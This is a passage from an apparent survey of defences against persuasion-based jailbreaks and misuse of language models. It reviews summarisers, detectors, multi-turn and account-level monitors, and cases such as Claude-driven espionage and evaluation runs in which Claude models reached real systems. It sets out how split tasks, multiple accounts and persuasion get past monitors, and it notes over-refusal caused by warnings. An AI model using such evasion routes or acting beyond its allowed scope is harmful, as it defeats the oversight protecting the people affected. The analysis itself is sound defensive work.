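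They then tried to get Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to fulfil 50 harmful goals. The attacker could go through all 40 techniques up to ten times for each goal and needed only one success. An attack success rate of 92% means that the attacker succeeded on 46 of the 50 goals, with up to 400 attempts at each. This rate can't be compared with the Wharton figures, which count single conversations.

Persuasion failed on every goal in three rounds against two Claude models of the time, and Zeng and colleagues left those models out of the defence tests. Persuasion worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2026, but on requests selected because models sometimes complied with them.

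The table shows how many goals still succeeded when the researchers applied various defences to the persuasive prompts. The last column is GPT-4's score on MT-bench, a general test of conversation marked out of 10.

| Defence | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Quality of GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Random changes to the prompt (four methods) | 82–92% | 76–88% | 80–86% | not reported |
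| RAIN (the model examines its own text) | 60% | 70% | 88% | not reported |
| Splitting words into smaller pieces | 24% | 62% | 76% | 8.75 |
| Rewording the prompt | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
| Warning in the system prompt | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| Summary by a general model | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Summary by a specially trained model | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

Some defences randomly drop, insert or swap small parts of the prompt and check whether the reply changes. They suit machine-tuned suffixes, which often stop working if a few characters change. They are less suited to persuasive paragraphs, because a few typing errors don't change the argument.

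Rewording has a similar limitation, because a faithful paraphrase of the locksmith's message would still mention the customer and her lost keys. Zeng and colleagues found that rewording and word-splitting protected Llama-2 better than the GPT models, and suggest that the more capable models could still understand the altered text. If so, these defences would protect current models even less.

RAIN, the only self-check in the comparison, stopped about a third of the persuasion attempts that otherwise succeeded on Llama-2, but only two of 46 on GPT-4.

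The warning in the system prompt was a single sentence telling the model that it was not easily persuaded and knew right from wrong. It worked well for so little effort, especially on GPT-3.5, and GPT-4's score on MT-bench hardly changed. But MT-bench consists of ordinary tasks, so it would not show whether the warning made the model refuse innocent questions that sound alarming. In later tests by Mia and colleagues, a similar reminder made Llama refuse 22% of such questions.

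### Reducing a request to its core

The most effective defence removed the persuasion before it reached the main model. A second model summarised the user's message as a short, plain request, and the main model received only the summary. The locksmith's message would become a question about getting past an immobiliser, with no mention of his trade or his customer.

Summarising should work because models already refuse many plainly worded harmful requests. In the first experiment, GPT-3.5 refused all the plain requests and complied only with persuasive versions. The summariser just has to find the request, which the main model can then refuse because of its existing training. The summariser doesn't have to recognise a persuasion technique, judge whether the request is harmful or decide whether the user is lying.

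A summary offers no protection if the main model would answer the plain request anyway. In the 2026 Wharton study, the three models often helped with requests about the substances even without persuasion, so a perfect summariser might at best have brought compliance back down to about 35%.

When Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to extract the core request, persuasive prompts still achieved 46% of their goals against GPT-4. A general summariser may keep some of the user's reasons because they are part of the message. The researchers therefore trained GPT-3.5 on pairs of persuasive prompts and their plain originals, and included harmless instructions so that it would not find a harmful question in every message. This version reduced the success rate to 2%.

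That is one goal out of 50, and a defence with a true failure rate of 8% would do at least as well in about one test in 12. The summariser's training prompts also used the same 40 techniques as the test, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar style of persuasion. Still, prompts refined by the PAIR method and machine-tuned suffixes each succeeded at most 8% of the time, although the summariser had not trained on either kind of attack.

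This protection gives honest users worse answers. GPT-4's quality score fell from 8.97 to 6.65, a much larger drop than with the warning. Most details in a message are not meant to persuade. For example, a user might ask for a formal apology to a client in under 200 words that mentions the late delivery but not the price. A summary that reduces this to "write an apology" leaves out instructions the model needs to answer well. The general summariser lowered quality just as much, so the loss seems to come from summarising itself, not from the special training.

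MT-bench does not measure the effect on the locksmith, whose request loses the one fact that might justify an answer. An operator could supply that fact from a more reliable source than his own word. Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists, for example, establishes who is asking independently of what they type. A summariser could then discard every claim in the message, and the system could tell the model which facts it had confirmed.

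Another option is to give the summary only to a safety check. If the summary passes, the main model answers the full message, including the details about length and tone. This should preserve the quality of ordinary answers, but the main model also receives the persuasive text, so the summary would give no further protection against a borderline request that passed the check.

### Detecting persuasion

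The alternative is to recognise a persuasive attack and block it. Perplexity filters miss fluent attacks. In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025) report that their persuasive prompts had an average perplexity of 23.6, compared with 15,895.5 for prompts with machine-tuned suffixes. Harmful requests followed only by a short, agreeable phrase averaged 52.5. A filter strict enough to catch typical persuasive prompts would therefore tend to block these blunter requests too.

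In *Before the Script, Set the Stage*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested persuasive conversations against GLM-4.7. A perplexity filter blocked none of the conversations, and a moderation model lowered attack success only from 70.0% to 67.5%.

A capable general model does better when it knows what to look for. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025), 48 students attacked Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. Their 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, averaged about three attacking messages each. The researchers sorted the methods into seven families, including persuasion. Attacks that included persuasion succeeded in 36 of 250 conversations (14.4%), compared with 7 of 110 (6.4%) when the students simply asked.

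The researchers then gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful attacks and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It flagged 60 of them (65.9%). When the prompt included the list of families and techniques, it flagged 71 (78.0%). With the list, GPT-5 flagged 13 attacks it had previously missed but missed two it had previously flagged, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

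In a separate test, GPT-5 had to name the techniques that were about to succeed. Even with the list, it identified only about a quarter of the families on average. It was evidently much better at detecting a problem than at explaining it, which is enough for a detector that only has to flag that something is wrong.

The 78% covers every kind of attack, so the rate for persuasion alone could be higher or lower. The test also contained no harmless conversations, so it couldn't measure how often they would be blocked. Giarrusso and colleagues argue that blocking a harmless prompt is less serious than missing an attack, but such mistakes still matter on a service where nearly every conversation is harmless. Using a list of persuasion techniques to detect attacks could block more harmless messages. The list includes appeals to authority, emotion and urgency, and an anxious nurse with a real emergency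 might use all three in one message.

Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK, a detector that reads a model's internal activations, caught between 24% and 74% of persuasive prompts when allowed to flag 5% of harmless ones.

### Persuasion in other languages

Most of these tests used English. For *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 rewrite 300 harmful questions with each of six techniques from Zeng and colleagues' list, then translated the results into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. They gave the resulting 7,200 prompts to five open models and had another model grade the replies.

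The average attack success rate per prompt was 72.3% in Hindi, 66.5% in Marathi, 66.4% in Bengali and 58.6% in Punjabi, compared with 66.2% in English. People who checked a sample of 100 replies in each language counted 67% as successes, while the grading model counted 73%, so the true rates may be a little lower.

Across the four Indian languages, persuasion added 39.1 percentage points to the success rate for Qwen3-8B and 31.6 for Gemma3-4B, but only 11.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, which already answered many of the plain questions. Summarising a message to its core works only if the model refuses the plain version, so it would help Llama much less than Qwen.

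Mondal and colleagues suspect that some Punjabi replies were too poor to count as harmful, so the lower figure for Punjabi doesn't necessarily mean that the models were safer in it. In a small test of Punjabi prompts about illegal activity, instructing a model to reply in English raised the success rate from 68.9% to 82.2%. A company that judged its defences by success rates in Punjabi could credit its safety training for protection that came from the model's poor Punjabi and would disappear as its Punjabi improved.

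### The defences side by side

The next table shows the results for each type of defence. Results with an arrow are attack success rates without and with the defence, except in the last row, which gives compliance without and with persuasion.

| Defence | Result | Model attacked | Date | Did the attacker adapt? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Blocked none | GLM-4.7 | September 2026 | To the model's replies | Chen and colleagues |
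| Moderation model | 70.0% → 67.5% | GLM-4.7 | September 2026 | To the model's replies | Chen and colleagues |
| Internal detector (MTK) | Caught 24–74% at a 5% false-alarm budget | Four small open models | 2026 | No | Tehabsim and colleagues |
| GPT-5 with a list of techniques | Caught 78.0% of successful attacks of all kinds | Minerva-7B | October 2025 | To the model, but not to the detector | Giarrusso and colleagues |
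| Rewording | 92% → 60% | GPT-4 | January 2024 | No | Zeng and colleagues |
| Self-check (RAIN) | 92% → 88% | GPT-4 | January 2024 | No | Zeng and colleagues |
| Warning in the system prompt | 92% → 38% | GPT-4 | January 2024 | No | Zeng and colleagues |
| Trained summariser | 92% → 2% | GPT-4 | January 2024 | No | Zeng and colleagues |
| Reasoning before the reply | 35.3% → 51.3% | Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash | May 2026 | No | Meincke and colleagues |

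Only the four rows from Zeng and colleagues compare defences on the same prompts. In those tests, changing what the model reads worked far better than looking for signs of an attack, provided the change removed the user's reasons. The newer studies of detection suggest the same, but they used other prompts, models and measures of success. The best result in the table is nearly three years old, and none of the later studies repeated it on a newer model.

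None of these attackers was trying to defeat a particular defence. The students who persuaded Minerva-7B faced no detector, and Zeng and colleagues wrote their prompts before applying the summariser. Anthropic's paid testers attacked its classifiers directly and could use any kind of persuasion, but the company's counts of successful jailbreaks don't separate persuasion from other methods.

There is even less evidence on self-correction. The experiments with backtracking and with rewriting a harmful draft used small open models, and few of their attacks relied on social influence. OpenAI's tests of longer reasoning in o1-preview and o1-mini combined 35 jailbreak techniques in a single score. None of these studies reports how often a leading model corrects itself after it has begun to comply with a persuasive request.

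The 2026 Wharton study comes closest to answering this question, because its models could reconsider before they replied. Running the same conversations with reasoning switched off would show how much the reasoning helped, and adding a self-check after each reply would show how many of the remaining harmful answers the model could catch. The researchers would also need to include requests from people with good reasons for asking, to measure how often the defences wrongly refuse them. Zeng and colleagues measured quality only on ordinary tasks, so even for the summariser, nobody knows how often it would turn away people with legitimate requests, such as locksmiths.

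## Can monitoring whole conversations and accounts find what single checks miss?

A check of only the latest message misses attacks that build up over several messages, such as the two-step requests in the 2026 Wharton study. In some attacks, no single message looks suspicious.

A man might ask a chatbot which company a certain woman works for, when its office closes, which bus stops outside and which evenings the local running club meets. Each question could be innocent, but a stalker with all four answers would know when and where to find her.

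### A harmful conversation made of harmless messages

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this problem Conversational Risk Accumulation. They treat a conversation *S* as a series of turns, each made up of a user's message and the model's reply. Risk has accumulated if three conditions hold:

*y*(*S*) = 1, max *g*(turn) < τ, and max *G*(turn, given all earlier turns) ≥ θ

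The first condition means that the conversation as a whole breaks the policy. In the second, *g* scores each turn on its own, and every score is below the per-turn threshold τ. In the third, *G* scores each turn using the conversation history, and at least one score reaches the conversation threshold θ.

Suppose the thresholds τ and θ are both 0.5. *g* might score the stalker's four questions 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so all four would pass. *G* takes the first three answers into account, so it might score the last question 0.8, and the system would step in before the model answered it.

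The third condition limits the definition to harm that some detector could find in the text. The locksmith's problem remains, because a friend planning a surprise party might ask the same four questions.

### Three signals

The first signal is drift from the opening topic, which is meant to catch a conversation that starts with routine help and moves by small steps towards something forbidden. A program converts the user's opening request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for a summary of the conversation at each later turn. Drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, so it ranges from 0 when they point in the same direction to 2 when they point in opposite directions.

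The second signal measures how much sensitive information the model has given away. The program records each person, organisation or place named in the replies, along with the facts disclosed about it. Each fact has a weight, from 0.05 for public information to 0.35 for the most restricted. The score is

*S*₂ = Σ (*w* × *a*²) / Σ *w*(max)

For each person or thing, *w* is the total weight of the facts disclosed so far, *a* is the fraction of its possible facts that have been disclosed, and *w*(max) is the total weight of all its possible facts. If the program tracks six equally sensitive facts about the woman, the score is about 0.005 after one fact, 0.125 after three and 1 after all six. Squaring *a* makes the score climb steeply as the profile nears completion.

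The third signal is a decline in refusals, which may mean that a user is gradually getting the model to comply. The program marks each reply as 1 if it contains a refusal or a hedge and 0 if it doesn't, fits a straight line to the marks in a recent window and reverses the sign of the slope. If six replies are marked 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, the slope is −0.2 and the signal is 0.2. The signal can rise only after the model has started to comply.

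Mishra and colleagues combined the three signals in two ways. The first was a weighted average that gave the most weight to accumulated information. The second was CRA-Net, a small neural network with about 52,000 parameters. It takes the three signals and a few other measurements as input and updates its risk estimate after each turn, so it can learn that a little drift matters more when sensitive information is also building up.

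### When length alone gives the answer

On CoSafe, a benchmark from 2024, the weighted average had an AUROC of 0.9999, but a program that only counted messages had an AUROC of exactly 1. This was because all 750 of CoSafe's gradual attacks had three user messages, while all 1,050 conversations in the comparison group had one.

The comparison group was also flawed because many of its conversations were direct attacks in a single message, so a low flag rate in that group did not measure false alarms on harmless traffic. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold on CoSafe and applied it to 120 ordinary multi-turn conversations, the weighted average flagged all of them.

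When the same 750 attacks were compared with 132 harmless conversations that also had three user messages, the AUROC of the weighted average fell to 0.083, far worse than chance. Honest users change the subject freely, and the drift signal responds to any change of subject, whether or not it leads towards harm.

The researchers built their own benchmark of 1,200 artificial conversations, each with eight user messages so that length could not reveal which were attacks. Every attack had a harmless counterpart on a similar topic. On this benchmark, the weighted average had an AUROC of 0.598, not much better than chance.

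Flaws in the signals were part of the problem. Some harmless conversations were about historical figures such as Marie Curie, while the matching attacks were attempts to get information about invented people. The program recognised more names and places in these harmless conversations, so it often gave them higher information scores than the attacks. The refusal signal relied on a list of keywords, and in a check of 200 excerpts it matched Llama Guard 3's verdicts only 11.5% of the time.

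CRA-Net did much better, with an AUROC of 0.993, but it had learned some of the benchmark's stock phrases. When the researchers used a language model to reword the templates and retrained CRA-Net on the new versions, its AUROC fell to 0.829. They trained another version so that the type of attack would be hard to identify from its internal representation, which was meant to make it rely less on features specific to one type. This version scored 0.919 on both the original and the reworded benchmark.

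### Attacks written by people

A harder test used CoSafe's 750 gradual attacks, which Mishra and colleagues describe as human-written, and 222 harmless conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by ChatGPT users. Each conversation had three user messages. Although CRA-Net was trained only on artificial conversations, it reached an AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.695 for the smallest Llama Guard 3 model and 0.997 for the smallest Qwen3Guard model.

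Both guard models read the full transcript, and neither was trained specifically for this benchmark. Qwen3Guard's result therefore suggests that a company may be able to monitor conversations with a good safety classifier that reads the whole exchange, rather than a new framework. However, the paper also lists a false-positive rate of 100% for Qwen3Guard when it catches 90% of attacks. That rate is incompatible with an AUROC above 0.95, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong.

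CRA-Net also ranked conversations much better than it classified them. At the threshold chosen on artificial conversations, it caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks and flagged 1.8% of harmless conversations. If 1 conversation in 10,000 were an attack, about 1 in 900 flagged conversations would be an attack. Catching 90% of attacks would have required a threshold that flagged 16.2% of the harmless conversations.

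Even these results may overstate how well detectors work. The attacks came from one collection and the harmless conversations from another, and the researchers had removed harmless conversations that contained unsafe keywords. A detector could do well partly by recognising which collection a conversation came from, as the probes in *When Benchmarks Lie* did.

CRA-Net also failed on some kinds of attack that it had not seen in training. Mishra and colleagues extended the benchmark to five types of attack, trained the network on four at a time and tested it on the fifth. It perfectly recognised attacks that gradually wear down refusals. But its AUROC was only 0.418 for attacks that collect facts about a person and 0.339 for attacks that split a forbidden request into innocent questions, both worse than chance. The researchers therefore don't recommend it as a general guard against unfamiliar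 attacks.

Computing the signals removes the speed advantage that is supposed to be the method's main attraction. The network needs only 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn conversation, but the signals took another 73 milliseconds per turn, while Llama Guard 3 read a whole conversation in 84 milliseconds. The signals took even longer in long conversations because the program recomputed them from the beginning each time. A company might still use them to give human reviewers an explanation, such as a record of which sensitive facts the model disclosed.

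### How early the alarm comes

In June 2026, the security company Zscaler published a larger detector that learns directly from the text. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*. They wanted to avoid feeding a whole conversation to a language model as one long text, because a transformer, the usual design for language models, compares each token with every other. Doubling the length therefore quadruples the number of comparisons, and a conversation of 24 turns with 256 tokens each would need about 38 million per layer.

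Their detector first reads each turn separately, which takes about 1.6 million comparisons per layer, and produces a short numerical summary of each. A second stage compares the summaries and looks back at particular words where needed. This stage might link a question in the ninth turn to a topic that the model refused in the third. The detector keeps only the latest 24 turns and the first 256 tokens of each, so it can't connect a request to anything outside those limits.

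Hu and colleagues trained it on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, including harmless ones of 20 or more turns so that length alone would not suggest an attack.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Zscaler's two-stage detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Same design, averaging the turns | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, latest four turns only | 36.2% | 3.4% |

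The second row shows the result of replacing the second stage, which compares turns, with a simple average. The detector missed about three times as many attacks because many harmless turns diluted the few suspicious ones.

The comparison with Claude favours Zscaler's detector, which was trained on many of the kinds of conversation in the test. More than half of the test attacks were generated for the benchmark in categories that the training data also covered, although the researchers removed close duplicates. A false-positive rate of 2.8% is also high for a busy service.

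Hu and colleagues define an early alarm as the first turn *t* at which the estimated probability of a jailbreak reaches the threshold:

alarm = min { *t* : *p*ₜ ≥ τ }

If the probabilities after each of five turns are 0.05, 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90 and the threshold is 0.5, the alarm comes at the fourth turn. But they didn't measure when their detector's alarms came. In the tests, the detector read each conversation up to the last user message, so 92.1% is the share of attacks it recognised by the end. The model might already have given harmful answers in earlier turns. The detector also learned from complete conversations, so it could do worse on one where the attack has only just begun.

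Mishra and colleagues measured how early CRA-Net raised its alarm on their original artificial benchmark. On average, it did so with 1.8 of the eight turns left. The version trained to hide the type of attack raised its alarm with 3.7 turns left, but at its threshold it flagged 29% of the harmless conversations, compared with under 1% for the first version. An alarm halfway through is much more useful than one near the end, but it is based on less evidence.

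### From one conversation to a whole account

A user can start a new conversation at any time, and a detector that reads only one conversation then loses the history. Monitoring the whole account keeps that history, and can also make a weak detector useful because evidence builds up across conversations.

CRA-Net caught 20.7% of attacks and flagged 1.8% of harmless conversations. Suppose a company used a detector with these rates and reviewed every account with at least five flags in 50 conversations. If the flags were independent, it would review about 99% of accounts used only for attacks and 0.2% of harmless ones. But real flags are not independent. A professional security tester may trigger the same false alarm every day, so someone still has to look at the account before closing it.

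Flags also miss activity that is harmful only in quantity. Anthropic had this problem in October 2024, when it released a feature that let Claude operate a computer. Someone who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. The two requests can be identical, but a click farm repeats its request over and over.

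Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe Anthropic's solution. A language model first summarises each interaction, reducing up to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images to a few hundred. The summary records what the user wanted and what happened as a result. A second step combines hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, into a report on the overall pattern. The report rates the potential harm and cites specific interactions as evidence.

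A member of Anthropic's safeguards team reads the reports that suggest serious harm. If the reviewer agrees that there may be a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of the others, because a summary could cite a few alarming exceptions from an otherwise ordinary account. Anthropic can then warn the user or close the account. Its self-assessment system, in which Claude rates its own conversations, also flags conversations for reviewers.

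Staff compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. These percentages measure how faithful the summaries were. Sumers and colleagues don't give a detection rate for misuse, so the results don't show how many abusive accounts the system found.

The system is also asked to flag anything clearly harmful that its instructions don't describe, and it found attempts to buy ingredients for explosives this way. In the early months, the worst misuse it found, apart from activity by known testers, was a limited amount of advertising spam.

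Clio, another Anthropic system, summarises conversations from many users and groups similar ones into clusters, so that analysts can see broad patterns of use. Hierarchical summarisation examines one user in depth. The two could complement each other, because a hundred accounts making nearly the same request might form a noticeable cluster even if each account looked ordinary.

### An espionage campaign in small pieces

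In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into computer systems. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

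The attackers built a program that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the attackers claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

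As with the locksmith's message, a check on one task would have had trouble telling an attacker from an honest user, since honest security testers ask for the same scans. The model instances carrying out the tasks didn't have the wider context either, because the attackers' program kept track of the operation and combined the results.

Anthropic says the attackers' sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than any human could type. This pace gave investigators evidence that didn't depend on the attackers' cover story, though it didn't prove an attack, because honest companies also run automated agents. Investigators also noticed that Claude was reading far more data than it was writing, a sign that it was sorting through stolen files.

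Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, closed accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. It has not said when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long it ran undetected. But the attackers broke into some of their targets before account monitoring ended the campaign.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every class of attacker the company investigated between December 2025 and August 2026 had adopted a similar method. In one case, criminals stole a business's key for accessing an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key makes account monitoring harder, because the account's past behaviour and verified identity belong to an honest customer.

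### Office paperwork for a propaganda campaign

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls them "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines".

The Russian group ran a supposed research centre in Latin America. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), its local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for and did much of the research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, but OpenAI found that they mainly used it to write internal reports for an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

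A propaganda filter would probably not have stopped such a report, because describing a research centre's activities is ordinary office work and the author may only want clear prose. But an investigator reading the whole user account could see that the reports described the operation from the inside. Huo (2026) notes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the reports shed light on campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

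The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the Iranian group used seven invented journalists, and counts nearly 100 articles. An article that argues a political position can be legitimate, but these were deceptive about who had written them, and a single request to draft or edit the text might contain no sign of that.

These bans also came after the work had reached the public. Outlets had already run the articles, and the Russian operators claimed that news organisations had picked up their false stories.

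### Traffic that no monitor read

All of these methods depend on the traffic reaching a monitor. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers against biological weapons had not run for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges in that time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

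The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to reviewers. Anthropic also couldn't rely on knowing the users, because outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even a less capable attacker.

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate safety tests, and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the safety tests. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both good and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

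This is reassuring, but staff read only the conversations that Sonnet 5 had flagged, so it depends on how well the model recognised dangerous ones. Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely to exist. Its February risk report did not cover the contractor platforms.

Anthropic found the other failure by searching old records. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during the company's cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left the connection open. OpenAI disclosed a similar event on July 21, and two days later Anthropic began to review 141,006 test runs. It found three incidents within a day, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations that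 it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

The review missed a fourth incident, from January. To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across those tests in August, about seven months after the incident, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

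Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million. Claude read those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar severity. The missing case was already known by then, but the wider search gave Anthropic better grounds for thinking there wasn't a fifth.

Better detectors would not have prevented either failure. Anthropic later found that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked the first three incidents, but it runs these tests without such safeguards to measure what a model can do. It has since added live monitors that can block dangerous actions during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company now also monitors most other internal use of its most advanced agents after the fact. A company can check for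 gaps in its monitoring by sending known test attacks through every route to its models and confirming that each one appears in the logs.

### Waiting, watching and divided accounts

Some of the delay is unavoidable because a pattern takes time to form. A click farm, for example, is recognizable only after many clicks. A company can shorten the delay by reviewing accounts more often or acting on weaker evidence, but acting on weaker evidence means investigating more honest customers. How much the delay matters depends on the harm. A few days may matter little in a propaganda campaign that runs for months, but an intruder can copy a database in a few hours.

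A temporary restriction can make acting early less harmful to honest users. Mishra and colleagues suggest that a system first ask the user to clarify what they want, then require extra confirmation or pass the conversation to a more cautious model, and end the conversation only if the risk persists. An honest user would lose some time but keep the account. However, these steps alert an attacker that something has been detected.

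Monitoring over weeks or months requires a company to keep what people write. Sumers and colleagues point out that having staff read traffic that no classifier has flagged would be impractical and raise privacy concerns. Summaries reduce how much staff have to read, but they can still contain a user's secrets, so Anthropic restricts access to them as it does to the original conversations.

Deleting records sooner protects users but limits later investigations. Anthropic found the January incident in August because it still had its own test transcripts. It keeps data from Fable 5 customers for only 30 days. If a company with that rule learned of a new kind of misuse seven months after it happened, the relevant records would already be deleted. Keeping everything for a year would preserve them, but a thief or a curious employee could then reach far more private conversations.

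An attacker who spreads work over several accounts weakens both kinds of monitoring. If two accounts each collect three of the six facts about the woman in the earlier example, each account has an information score of only 0.125, even though the person behind them has the full profile. If someone divides 50 harmful conversations among ten accounts, the five-flag rule has a less than 1% chance of catching any of the accounts.

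To see the whole operation, the company has to recognise that the accounts belong together. Grouping similar conversations can help, but honest users also have similar conversations, especially when they work for the same firm or follow the same tutorial. Location is unreliable too. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia, so the operators of the fake research centre used VPNs, which hide a user's location. Linking accounts more reliably would require more information about customers, which would further reduce their privacy.

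Some attackers also divide their work among companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian influence campaign that returned after OpenAI exposed it in October 2024. OpenAI banned more of the group's accounts in 2025, but the group was also making videos with other companies' tools, and OpenAI could close only the accounts on its own service. Anthropic shares what it learns with other companies and the authorities, which may help them find the rest of an operation, but only after someone has detected the first part.

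## What happens when the attacker keeps trying?

An attacker who gets a refusal can reword the request and send it again. Suppose each try has a 2% chance of success, whatever happened on earlier tries. The chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *p* is the chance of success on each try. For 100 tries, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A defence that stops 98% of attempts would therefore fail against most people who are willing to spend a day on it.

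The odds change if failing has a price. Suppose the company also closes the account after 20% of failed tries. The attacker can continue only if a try fails and the account survives, which happens 78.4% of the time (0.98 × 0.8). If *c* is the chance that a failed try closes the account, the chance of ever succeeding is

*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*)) = 0.02 / 0.216

or about 9%. On average, the account lasts fewer than five tries.

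An attacker can undo most of this by opening new accounts. With ten accounts, the chance of success is 62%, and with 21 it is back to 87%. Closing accounts forces the attacker to open more of them, here about 11 on average for one success, but it doesn't make any single try less likely to work. That is a small obstacle if a new account needs only an email address, and a large one if it needs a verified identity.

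The calculation also assumes that the success rate stays at 2% per try. Attackers who learn from refusals can do better. If learning doubled the rate to 4%, the chance of success would rise to 98% over 100 tries, or to 17% with a single account that the company might close. But a 2% average can also come from a method that always works on two goals out of 100 and never on the others, in which case repeating it doesn't help. A success rate per attempt doesn't distinguish these cases, so it helps when a test reports how results change with the number of attempts, as OpenAI's does for GPT-6 Astra.

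Honest customers also trigger detectors, which limits how readily a company can close accounts. If a detector flagged 1% of harmless prompts and each flag had a 20% chance of closing the account, a customer who sent 500 harmless prompts would have a 63% chance of losing the account. If the detector flagged only 0.05% of harmless prompts, the chance would be 5%. A rate limit harms honest customers less than closing their accounts. If an account that has triggered several flags can send only ten prompts a day, an attacker whose prompts each have a 2% chance of success needs five days on average to succeed, and the company can use that time to investigate.

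### Testing against someone who can respond

A static test runs a fixed set of attacks against a defence, while an adaptive test lets the attacker study the defence and change method in response. The two can give very different impressions of the same system. When it launched Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model had complied with none of an outside partner's single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with or without 30 public jailbreak techniques. Yet the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak during brief testing.

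Anthropic also ran a test between these extremes, in which an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task and could restart or go back whenever a safeguard blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than the company's earlier public models. The tasks were simple, and some only involved encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic tasks.

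Researchers who study image classifiers learned the value of adaptive tests from repeated failures. Someone can alter a picture slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, and many papers have proposed ways to prevent or detect this. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts that other researchers regularly broke these defences, even ones published at leading conferences, with variants of simple, well-known attacks. In 2017, two researchers got past ten methods for detecting altered images.

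Training an image classifier on a fixed set of altered pictures didn't protect it for long. Meaningful protection required creating new attacks against the classifier throughout its training, and that protection covered only the kinds of attack used in training.

Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers who defend language models have repeated the mistake. Many test a defence on old jailbreak prompts, or run a general-purpose search program without adapting it to the defence. Language models are also harder to test than image classifiers. Programs that need little compute are better than people at fooling an image classifier, but skilled people still outperform programs at jailbreaking. A thorough test therefore needs human attackers, who are expensive.

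Even a thorough test can't prove that a defence works. If 300 independent attacks all fail, each attack could still have a 1% chance of success, since a defence that weak would pass the test about 5% of the time. An attacker who kept trying would need 100 attempts on average to beat it.

### Twelve defences, tested again

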